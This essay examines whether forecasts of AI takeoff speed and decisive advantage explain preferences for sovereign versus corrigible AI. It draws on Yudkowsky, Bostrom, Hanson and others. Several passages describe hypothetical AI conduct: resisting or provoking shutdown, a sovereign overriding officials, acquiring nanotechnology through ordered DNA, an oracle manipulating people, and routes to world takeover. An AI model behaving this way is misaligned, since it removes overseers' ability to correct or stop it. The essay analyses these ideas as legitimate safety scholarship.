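# How expectations about takeoff speed and decisive advantage shape the choice between sovereign and corrigible AI

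## Takeoff, decisive advantage, and the two kinds of AI

Some researchers want the first AI system far more capable than people to be a sovereign, meaning that it has an open-ended mandate to act in the world by its own judgement, without waiting for human orders or approval. Others want it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its human overseers correct, retrain or shut it down, and does not work against them when they do. A common explanation traces the split to forecasts. Supposedly, people who expect a sudden jump in capability that leaves one system in charge lean towards a sovereign, while those who expect gradual progress among many systems lean towards corrigibility.

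### An AI asked to end a pandemic

Suppose a government has one AI that is much better at science and planning than any person, and asks it to end a pandemic.

If the AI is a sovereign, the request is only one of the things it considers. It designs a vaccine, decides who should get it first, and perhaps closes the borders. The health minister objects to the closure. The AI weighs the objection and keeps the borders shut if it judges that the closure will save enough lives. Its mandate covers whatever it judges to be good, so after the outbreak ends it may move on to the farms and laboratories where the next one could begin. This could go very well, but only if the AI's idea of the good is right, because nobody can remove the AI if its idea is wrong.

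The best-known proposal for what a sovereign AI should aim at is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and would act where those improved wishes converge. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes CEV as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, and notes that it leaves open how much agreement among people would be enough.

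If the same AI is instead a corrigible assistant, it proposes a vaccine and a plan, and carries out the parts that officials approve. If the minister tells it to stop, it stops, even when it estimates that more people will die as a result. If engineers find a fault in the way it counts deaths, it lets them retrain it. A good outcome therefore depends much more on the minister.

Corrigibility is hard to achieve, even though it sounds like the modest option. Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Nate Soares and co-authors about an AI with an off switch. Suppose the designers give the pandemic AI a score for every outcome, including the one in which someone switches it off. If shutdown scores too low, the AI has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If shutdown scores too high, the AI has a reason to behave so badly that people press the switch. If the designers set the score so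 that the AI is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

A task-limited system is similar to a corrigible one. It carries out a bounded task for its operators and then stops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a genie, and Yudkowsky calls it a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence). The two properties often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. For example, a task-limited AI might resist anyone who tried to switch it off before the last patient recovered, while a corrigible AI might run a country's hospitals for decades under supervision. Bounding the task is also harder than it looks. Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of an AI told to make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be certain of its count, so it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the planet into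 counting machinery. For the same reason, a pandemic AI told to stop after the last infection could go on testing everyone indefinitely.

### Speed, continuity and lead

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as humans to AI far more capable than all of humanity. Takeoff speed refers to how much calendar time this transition takes. Authors use different standards for "fast" and "slow", which causes a lot of confusion.

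*Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that he classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Duration matters because it affects what people can do in the meantime. If takeoff lasts days, the AI that a ministry consulted about a vaccine on Monday may be beyond anyone's supervision by Friday, before the first trial has begun. If it lasts decades, governments will have used several generations of AI on several outbreaks and learned some of what goes wrong. According to the catalogue of terms *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom likewise reasoned that a slow takeoff gives institutions time to react and lets developers test each more powerful system before the next.

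The alignment researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead, and a takeoff that is slow by his measure can be moderate by Bostrom's. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year brings once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, as she describes it, AI systems improve AI software for some months with little visible effect on the outside world, then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop has to include physically automating everything that goes into making AI. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, far faster than in Bostrom's slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries.

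Progress is continuous if each step in capability is small compared with the one before. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* proposes testing this by checking whether AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, but notes that the result depends on which period one extrapolates from. For example, a projection based on the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial growth of the nineteenth.

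Continuous progress can also be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress has no sudden jump, but AI still goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

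A lead is how far ahead in time the foremost project is of the next one. If one laboratory's AI can design the vaccine in March and its nearest rival's can do so in September, the lead is six months. Whether that matters depends on what the leader can do in six months. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, in which a project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Cotra links this to speed, saying that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it translated into a centuries-long lead in weapons.

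The definition is about ability. The laboratory in the example might hold an advantage of that kind, end the pandemic, and go home.

If someone uses a decisive advantage, one possible result is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The agency could be a machine, but his examples also include a dictatorship and a democratic world republic. The opposite is a multipolar world, where several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

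### Why speed does not settle who wins

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map the debate, treats "fast", "discontinuous" and "one winner" as three separate outputs, and some forecasts combine them in unexpected ways.

The economist Robin Hanson expects a fast but multipolar takeoff, with rapid growth coming from whole brain emulation, or software copies of human brains. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarises his analysis, in which the world economy could then double on a timescale of months. This is fast by economic standards, but only moderate on Bostrom's scale. Hanson does not expect one project, or even a small set of projects, to outstrip everyone else, because he sees AI as an input to the whole economy, like electricity. In such a world, many firms might use emulated virologists in a race to sell a vaccine within weeks, and no firm could give orders to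 the others.

The usual reference for a slow takeoff with a single winner is Kokotajlo (2019), *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He granted a forecast he attributed to Christiano, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the pace, which is gradual compared with a takeoff of days. He then argued from military history, claiming that several times since about 1700 the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier (the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860). At 10 to 100 times that pace, a lead of 3 years, or even 0.3, should give the same advantage. A project might build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

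He later withdrew the main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which speeds up everybody, its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He kept a narrower claim, that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage. The scenario is therefore coherent, but there is less reason to expect it than he first thought.

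A single authority could still emerge if takeoff is slow. Bostrom thought that support for a singleton could build gradually if states found they could not otherwise stop arms races or solve other coordination problems. This route does not require a technological winner. Forethought examined an economic route, in which growth speeds up after AGI and the leading country pulls ahead until it produces over 99% of world output. It concluded that this could happen without aggression, but only if the leader tried hard.

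Takeoff speed and decisive advantage are still related. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that a slow takeoff is more likely to be multipolar because commercial developers would license out copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. Christiano reached a similar view in a comment under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, another instalment of the reading guide. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Economists have not settled how long a lead lasts. RAND contrasts the view that rivals imitate and invest until early advantages erode with the view that AGI might let a leader entrench itself permanently. A forecast of takeoff speed is some evidence about how concentrated power will be, but a person can hold almost any combination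 of views on the two.

### The first system and the long run

"Sovereign or corrigible?" also conflates the question of what the first very powerful AI should be with the question of what should govern the world in the long run, after the dangerous period has passed.

Someone could consistently want a corrigible AI to end the pandemic next year and hope that a sovereign AI will one day look after the planet's health, once people have had a century to work out what they want from it and how to check that they have got it. Whether this person seems to support or oppose sovereign AI will depend on whether the discussion is about the next decade or the next thousand years.

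An AI might also begin as a sovereign and later hand control back. In a passage that Burden and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially, and left open how much of that power a friendly AI would choose to use, and for how long. Even an AI that stayed in charge would not have to run everything. Bostrom imagined a machine singleton that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life.

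A singleton need not be a sovereign AI, since a world government could rule with the help of thoroughly corrigible machines. Kokotajlo mentions a project that has a decisive advantage and uses it only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI. That plan doesn't require the AI to act on its own judgement of what is good.

### What would count as evidence

The simple explanation is that expecting a sudden takeoff with a single leader leads people to want the first powerful AI to be a sovereign, while expecting a gradual takeoff among many systems leads them to want a corrigible one.

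If one AI will hold nearly absolute power within days, its overseers will have no time to correct it and no rival will be able to restrain it, so its designers need to give it the right values at the start. If many AIs improve over years, no single one has to be right about everything, because people can fix mistakes as they appear, and courts and competitors can still act as checks.

The same forecasts can just as sensibly support the opposite preferences. If there will be only one chance, an error in the AI's values is permanent, which seems an excellent reason to want an off switch. And someone who expects many rival systems might conclude that only a benevolent sovereign could prevent a ruinous race between them; Bostrom lists avoiding arms races first among the coordination problems that a singleton could solve. Since the forecasts do not determine the preference, finding the two together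 in someone's writing is little evidence that one led to the other. The people who write about this are also few and have read one another's work for years, so they may have picked up both views together.

Two kinds of evidence would count for more, and the written record from the Singularity Institute in 2000 to the AI companies of 2026 is long enough to look for both. One is an explicit argument that the AI should be sovereign, or corrigible, *because* takeoff will go a certain way. The other is a change in which kind of AI someone wants to build, following a change in their takeoff forecast. If their forecast changes a lot but their target doesn't, or their target changes without a new forecast, the simple explanation is doubtful in that case.

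Expectations about takeoff speed and decisive advantage have at least three rivals as explanations for which kind of AI people prefer. People may choose the target they think somebody can actually build. CEV has no blueprint and the off switch has the problems described above, so an engineer could reasonably choose either, and should change her mind after a relevant technical result whatever she thinks about speed. People may also differ about how far anyone can check an AI's values before relying on them. If nobody can, a corrigible system at least offers a chance to undo the mistake, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Finally, they may differ about whom they trust with power. A corrigible AI that ends a pandemic for a good minister will also help a bad one use the emergency to cancel elections. Anyone who fears ministers and company directors more than faulty machine values has a reason to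 prefer a sovereign, although the sovereign's values also have to come from somebody.

These explanations overlap with the forecasts. A short takeoff leaves less time to verify anything, so an author who writes that there will be no time to check the AI's values is making a claim about both speed and verification. One way to separate the two is to ask what the author would want if takeoff were just as fast but the AI's values could be inspected. If the author would then choose a sovereign over a corrigible system, the original preference depended largely on the difficulty of checking, and speed mattered mainly because it made checking harder.

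## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI, 2000 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligent AI. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, meaning roughly one that benefits people and does not harm them.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky described a blunder he had made about morality at sixteen. It led him to assume that a powerful self-improving system would be friendly without any work on its goal, so he only had to build it and "wave it cheerily on its way". He was twenty before he admitted there was a problem. By the time he decided that the system's goal needed work, his view of morality had changed, but he still expected self-improvement to produce something enormously powerful.

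### Why the goal had to be right at launch

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out both the takeoff forecast and the plan. Yudkowsky's default scenario had a single "seed" AI, a program that improves its own code. Each improvement would make it a slightly better programmer, so the next would come sooner. He thought a takeoff of weeks or hours was most likely. When takeoff starts depends on how well the AI can rewrite itself and how much computing power it has, not on how much the programmers have taught it about ethics. If researchers took longer to reach that point, they would have faster computers, so takeoff would begin from a less intelligent AI and go faster.

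*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a book chapter published in 2008, compares a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. The team added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission. From then on the reaction grew by itself. If each improvement to an AI likewise leads to slightly more than one further improvement, the AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman without anyone adding anything remarkable.

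An AI that far ahead would have no rival. In 2001 Yudkowsky sketched one way it could gain physical power. If it had worked out how proteins fold, it could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. It would then have nanotechnology in about the time the two laboratories take to deliver.

People also couldn't count on correcting the AI afterwards. Yudkowsky had noticed that an AI maximising a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. He also described a "Bayesian Boundary", the point at which the AI understands its programmers well enough to predict whatever they would tell it. Their instructions then give it no new information. If the minister objected to closing the borders during a pandemic, the AI would already have considered her objection. It might still do what she wanted, but only if it already cared about her reasons.

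So the goal had to be right at launch, but Yudkowsky thought the programmers would almost certainly make some mistake. He proposed spending less effort on listing good and bad actions and more on how the AI would learn to tell them apart. The AI should treat what the programmers say as evidence about what is good, not as the definition of it. It could then recognise typing errors at first, later notice when a programmer had a fact wrong, and eventually find flaws in the programmers' moral reasoning.

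During development the AI would be corrigible in many respects. For example, Yudkowsky proposed counting the AI's self-improvements. If it normally made 1,000 a day, it should stop improving itself and call the programmers once 50,000 had gone by without review, and should save itself and shut down at 51,000. This was to give people time to catch up at the start of a takeoff. But he did not think anyone could justify a permanent delay to a Friendly AI, or to any AI with sensible goals. The programmers were to correct the AI only until it became better than them at spotting mistakes.

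This argument explicitly bases the choice of a sovereign on expectations about takeoff, which supports the simple explanation. But Yudkowsky complicated that explanation by treating a hard takeoff as a safety margin as well as a prediction. He wrote that a designer of Friendly AI should assume a takeoff of hours, an AI with its own nanotechnology and no chance to pull the plug, just as an engineer designs a bridge for more and heavier lorries than she expects. A design that survives all this should also work for an AI that only runs the traffic lights. Someone who thought a hard takeoff fairly unlikely could accept that reasoning.

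Yudkowsky also had an argument for a single ruling system that doesn't depend much on takeoff speed. Suppose every AI that reaches superintelligence sets up a society with its own rules. Most of these societies are decent, but sooner or later one of them attacks everybody another AI isn't defending. If the defences are perfect, a society whose rulers torture their subjects is also safe from interference. These problems would be much the same if the AIs arrived one at a time over a century. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would probably conclude that one system had to run underneath all the others to prevent them. He called it a Sysop, after the operator of a computer system, and imagined it as closer to a law of physics than to a government.

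Yudkowsky argued that people fear concentrated power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that a machine need not have that tendency. He saw no good reason why a Friendly AI shouldn't race to superintelligence and take all the physical power it could get. Someone who shared his forecast but had less faith that a machine would stay uncorrupted would have stopped well short of that.

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

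In 2001, Yudkowsky's working model of Friendliness was an AI that respects each individual's wishes. By 2004 he had replaced it with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which starts from humanity as a whole. Both are goals for a sovereign AI, and he switched between them without revising his forecast.

Yudkowsky introduced CEV with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. CEV extends this idea from facts to values. The AI would model each person as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up in longer contact with everyone else. If Fred wants to kill Steve but would be horrified by that wish once his hatred had faded, the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

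Yudkowsky did not intend to settle where these wishes converge by a simple majority vote. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to record how uncertain each extrapolation was, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. An incomprehensible wish of our distant future selves would be a poor reason to push people into something, but it might be a good reason to stop them from doing something they would regret. (He had doubts about building these weights into the first version, and said so in the same document, which he considered out of date two days after writing it.)

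The AI was not supposed to force an answer when people's wishes conflicted. If humanity's volition turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was meant to fail visibly and safely, with the AI calling a programmer or shutting down.

CEV is a sovereign, but it need not rule for long, because Yudkowsky presented it as an "initial dynamic", a process for getting started. Its main job was to determine what humanity would want in its place, which could be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution, or nothing at all. On SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, he explained that the collective volition might choose to write some code other than a Friendly AI. He hoped that CEV would give people breathing space, and that ordinary votes would take over as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

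The same feature was his protection against moral error. Yudkowsky complained that other people proposed to give AI a few great moral principles without asking what would happen if those principles were wrong. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. Much of what people in 2000 took for granted would have appalled people in 1800, and a programmer who fixes today's morality in an AI imposes its limits on everyone who comes later. He chose a collective process over an individual one for a similar reason. A collective process can decide to give everyone complete control over their own affairs, but an individual one cannot decide to become collective.

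The programmers would keep an off switch until the launch, but Yudkowsky ruled out any means of steering the outcome ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). He thought that adjusting it to their own taste would amount to taking over the world. They might appoint a Last Judge to approve or reject the predicted outcome. If the Judge rejected it, they could try another way of extrapolating, perhaps three times in all. Yudkowsky thought they would at some point have to make a final decision and launch the AI irrevocably.

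One objection to CEV is that humanity's considered wishes could be awful. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of extrapolated people were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that nothing in CEV rules this out. A correspondent who disliked a majority coercing anyone was told that either humanity decides or the programmers do. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to write in a bill of rights, but a weaker one to someone who would rather not launch a sovereign at all. Yudkowsky's reason for launching one anyway was that careless people with ever faster computers would otherwise build something that killed everyone. The case for launching therefore depended on this forecast much more than the content of CEV did.

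### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the forecast with Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence). They agreed that machines would eventually outthink people and that growth could then become very fast. They disagreed about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world by itself.

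Hanson thought this very unlikely. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because others copied, bought or traded for what the leaders had. He expected AI to consist mainly of many useful tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge, with no master insight that one team could keep to itself. Projects that adopted common standards and swapped parts would then overtake one that tried to make everything itself.

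Yudkowsky replied that economic history was the wrong precedent because farmers and factory owners all had the same human brains, so it includes no case of growth that improved the brain itself. The closest precedent, in his view, was evolution, where a fairly small change from the brains of our ape ancestors gave one species control of the planet, and the other apes did not gain any of the improvement through trade. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could exchange parts of their minds as easily as firms exchange machines.

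Yudkowsky expected the first AI to cross the threshold to decide the future, so he thought its goal mattered more than almost anything else. Hanson expected power to remain spread among people, firms and machines that depended on one another, and he looked to law, property and trade to keep peace among those with different values. He also worried that believing in a winner-takes-all outcome gives people a reason to treat every rival project as an enemy.

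CEV was already a partial answer to that last worry. One of its stated purposes was to leave people with nothing to fight over. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what a team of cautious al-Qaeda programmers would advise him to do if they could not tell him to favour Islam. He thought they would tell him to include the whole world. But he also said he didn't know whether two careful projects would agree on the details, and a rival government would have had to trust that his intentions were good.

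Hanson's position does not fit the simple explanation neatly. He forecast many competing systems, but this did not lead him to demand a corrigible AI. If no single AI can take over, the choice between a sovereign and a corrigible system matters much less.

### Who would build it

Yudkowsky expected the first project to determine the outcome, so he wanted it to be one that took Friendliness seriously, and the only such project he knew of was the institute's. In 2001 he wrote that the institute aimed to create a self-improving AI deliberately, and that he expected to be the lead researcher once coding began. He also hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other laboratories. The Evangelist would stay out of the institute's own project and so could sign the other laboratories' confidentiality agreements. If a company unexpectedly found itself in a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to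 call the Evangelist, who was to tell nobody else, not even him.

The institute's official aims softened over the years. By 2010 its mission was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of survival. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Burden et al. could not date the shift from building AI to making it safe, and there may not have been a single date. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky still said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that the someone was "us".

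In 2013 the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave up its conferences and rationality training to concentrate on mathematical research. In a post that June, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, explained that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on the wording of a new mission statement. Under it, MIRI's purpose was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a good effect, and it would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary, but noted that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a functional equivalent, creating the AI.

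Yudkowsky confirmed this in a strategy conversation the same year with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the mission was to deal with it. He had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AI project thirty years later and handing over results. The work could happen outside MIRI, but only in a project with a reasonable level of concern.

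The two people running this small organisation saw the danger the same way but disagreed about whether it should expect to build the AI itself. They seem to have differed over how far they could rely on outsiders, not over whether an intelligence explosion was likely, since that was the premise of all the organisation's work.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had been arguing against the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI since 2004. He objected that a small team cannot see its own philosophical errors, yet a team that builds a sovereign has to permanently settle questions about rational choice, knowledge and value. Dai pointed to Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical ideal of how to learn from evidence), two of the ideas that people at the institute most admired. Both had looked very good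 at first but later turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. He asked how the team could ever be confident enough to stake the future on more ideas of that quality.

CEV was supposed to tolerate mistakes about values, which offers some protection. But its method for finding and correcting them depends on further philosophical assumptions, such as what counts as "knowing more" or whose wishes count. Yudkowsky accepted that the starting process had to be good enough to improve itself, but Dai doubted that its designers could tell whether it was.

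In the 2013 replies, one person agreed that the problem was real but thought that talking about it would not help yet. In this person's view, MIRI would have to try several strategies, and its mathematical work would be useful whether a small team or the wider academic world finished the job. Dai answered that the work was risky in the meantime, because results on decision theory might help people build ordinary AI sooner. Another participant doubted this, saying the research had more to do with keeping an AI's goals stable than with making it intelligent. Dai also thought a large open research programme was almost certainly unsafe, because impatient people would use its results before the safety work was complete.

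Dai's position doesn't fit the simple explanation well. He said that he shared most of MIRI's assumptions, and he even saw it as a drawback that faster AI progress would leave less time to establish a singleton first. Yet he opposed having a small team build a sovereign, and preferred to delay AI and use the time to make people more intelligent. He and Yudkowsky disagreed much less about takeoff than about how well a few clever people can check their own philosophy.

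Yudkowsky later moved somewhat in this direction. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes CEV for a very advanced AI only if its developers are extremely confident they can align it with complicated targets. MIRI turned to a more limited system for the first attempt.

Dai restated his objection in 2025, and argued that the old plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. One researcher replied that the argument proves too much, since plenty of amateurs are overconfident about the codes they invent, but an expert cryptographer can still know that a system is secure against certain kinds of attack, given certain mathematical conjectures. This shows that confidence can be justified in a field full of overconfident people. But a serious cipher usually goes through years of public attacks before banks rely on it, whereas on Yudkowsky's forecast a sovereign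 would be launched only once.

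## Bostrom's Superintelligence: from a fast takeoff to a single winner

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about takeoff to a general readership, and Burden et al. note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Yudkowsky had gone almost directly from a self-improving program to the question of its goal. Bostrom first asked how quickly a machine could become more intelligent, then whether the leading project would end up in control, and then what sort of machine to build. Separating these questions lets readers check how much each answer depends on the one before.

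### The growth equation

*Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's model of takeoff in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. For example, a team may improve a chess program quickly while it has obvious faults, then slowly once they are gone, because recalcitrance has risen.

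At first, people supply all the effort to improve the system, but as it gets better at research, it contributes to its own improvement. Bostrom called the point after which the system supplies most of the effort the "crossover". From then on, optimization power is roughly proportional to the system's intelligence, and the shape of the takeoff depends on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance is constant, a system that is twice as intelligent does twice as much research and improves twice as fast. If intelligence is I, optimization power is aI and recalcitrance is k, then dI/dt = (a/k)I, so intelligence grows exponentially, as I = I₀e^(at/k). If the first doubling takes twelve months, so does every later one, and after four years the system is 16 times as intelligent as at the start.

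*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* also works through a case from the book in which recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, which gives dI/dt = (a/k)I². A system that is twice as intelligent then improves four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six and the one after that three, and infinitely many fit into 24 months. Something would run out before then, but growth could be extremely fast until it did.

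Before takeoff, falling recalcitrance would look fairly ordinary, with a fixed team on a constant budget doubling the system's capability at regular intervals. This trend would become explosive once the system did the research itself. But if the team had to keep growing to maintain the trend, recalcitrance was falling more slowly, or not at all. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, growth is only linear, and the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months. The equation allows all these cases, so a forecast of fast takeoff needs evidence about recalcitrance.

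Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance could be low around human level because of "overhangs". There might be a lot of computing power ready for any program that could use it well, and libraries full of text for any program that could understand it. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* thought this was weak support for a fast takeoff, since both overhangs were one-off gains that had probably been used up. Continuing hardware growth helps all software, not just AI. The argument for a fast takeoff therefore depended on a huge increase in optimization power.

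*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time, and it emphasizes how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. For example, if each generation of AI takes at least a month to train and test, there can be at most twelve generations in a year, however capable they are.

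### How speed turns a lead into an advantage

Bostrom thought that if takeoff lasted only days or weeks, one project would probably finish it before another independent project began. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, and a takeoff of intermediate length could have either result. *The polarity problem* makes the same point by comparing how quickly the first powerful AI gains power with how long the next one takes to appear.

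Suppose capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead of its rival. The leader has then completed L/T more doublings, so it is 2^(L/T) times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 256 times | about 17 million times |

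A six-month lead hardly matters at the slowest pace in the table but could be enormous at the fastest. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's also keeps rising. In the 24-month example above, a rival six months behind has half the leader's capability at month 18, a seventh at month 23, and about a sixtieth three days before the 24 months end.

The formula treats the lead in time as fixed, which is reasonable if each project speeds up only when its own AI starts doing the research. Suppose the leader goes from doubling every year to doubling every month, and its rival makes the same change six months later. The lead in time is still six months, but the ratio rises from 1.4 to 64. If the speed-up instead comes from published research and reaches both projects on the same day, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the lead in time shrinks to two weeks. So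 a fast takeoff favours the leader only to the extent that it can keep its rival from using the same source of speed.

The leader might not be able to keep its lead. A rival could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and close most of the gap very quickly if it had the chips to run them. Staff change jobs, and rivals can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Some developers also choose to publish their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial but found the longer-term ones complex. One of his concerns was that sharing code and science could leave competitors so close together that none could take time for a safety measure without falling behind.

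### A decisive advantage without a sudden takeoff

Kokotajlo wrote his 2019 post in reply to people who thought that, because sudden technological jumps are rare, they could dismiss Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of one project winning. He answered with the comparison to military history described earlier, in which a decisive lead shrinks from thirty years to three or less because everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast.

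Kokotajlo was holding L/T constant in the formula. The ratio between the two sides depends on how many doublings separate them, so it stays the same when the lead and the doubling time are both divided by ten. This part of his argument is sound, provided that the old military ratios carry over to AI. But as he accepted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, even the shorter lead is hard to keep when most new ideas are public.

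Other replies questioned whether ideas were the right thing to count, since a project gains less from keeping its discoveries secret if progress depends mostly on chips, energy and data. Kokotajlo answered that one project might then have more computing power than the others and pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Another complication was that firms often buy technology from one another, but he thought a leader could still hoard its innovations while selling access to what it made.

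These exchanges leave open the possibility of a soft takeoff with a single winner, but some mechanism would have to preserve the leader's advantage for years, rather than the few days needed in a fast takeoff.

### From capability to control of the world

An AI that is 64 times as capable as its rival does not necessarily have 64 times as much power. It might design vaccines 64 times as fast and still have to wait just as long for trial results. It is also unclear what the number would measure, since the growth equation has no natural unit for intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the book's treatment of the nature of intelligence is its biggest problem.

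*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes questions for anyone who claims that an AI could take over. One is whether the plan uses existing technology, such as drones, or needs a breakthrough in nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Another question is how long someone would need to control the AI for the plan to work. A rogue employee might control it for a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup for a few days. If the plan requires two years of factory building, everyone else has that time to respond.

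The leader also has to be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though it is debatable whether it would have succeeded. Bostrom thought that several things hold human organisations back, including fear of failure, internal disagreement and the limited appeal of ever more resources. He expected these to matter less to an AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goal. So his argument that a decisive advantage leads to a single ruler is stronger when an AI holds the advantage than when a government does.

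Bostrom also saw dangers in a multipolar outcome, in which no single project wins the race. In his chapter on such outcomes, cheap copies of digital workers could push wages down to almost nothing, and competition could remove much of what makes life worth living. A multipolar world might also produce a single ruler later. Someone who accepted this account would have reason to worry about the goals of AI systems even if no project won.

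### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom divided possible superintelligent systems into four "castes". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* relates these to his two general approaches to safety, which are limiting what the AI can do and shaping what it wants.

An oracle only answers questions. If the health minister asks it how to stop a pandemic, it supplies a formula for a vaccine and people decide whether to make it. This limits how the AI can act on the world. People can isolate it, or put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. Even an oracle with bad goals may be useful if its answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a mathematical proof. People are less protected when they can't check an answer, because the oracle could choose it to manipulate them. Yudkowsky had also warned that an oracle isn't passive, since a system that can find answers this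 good has to plan how to acquire knowledge and improve itself.

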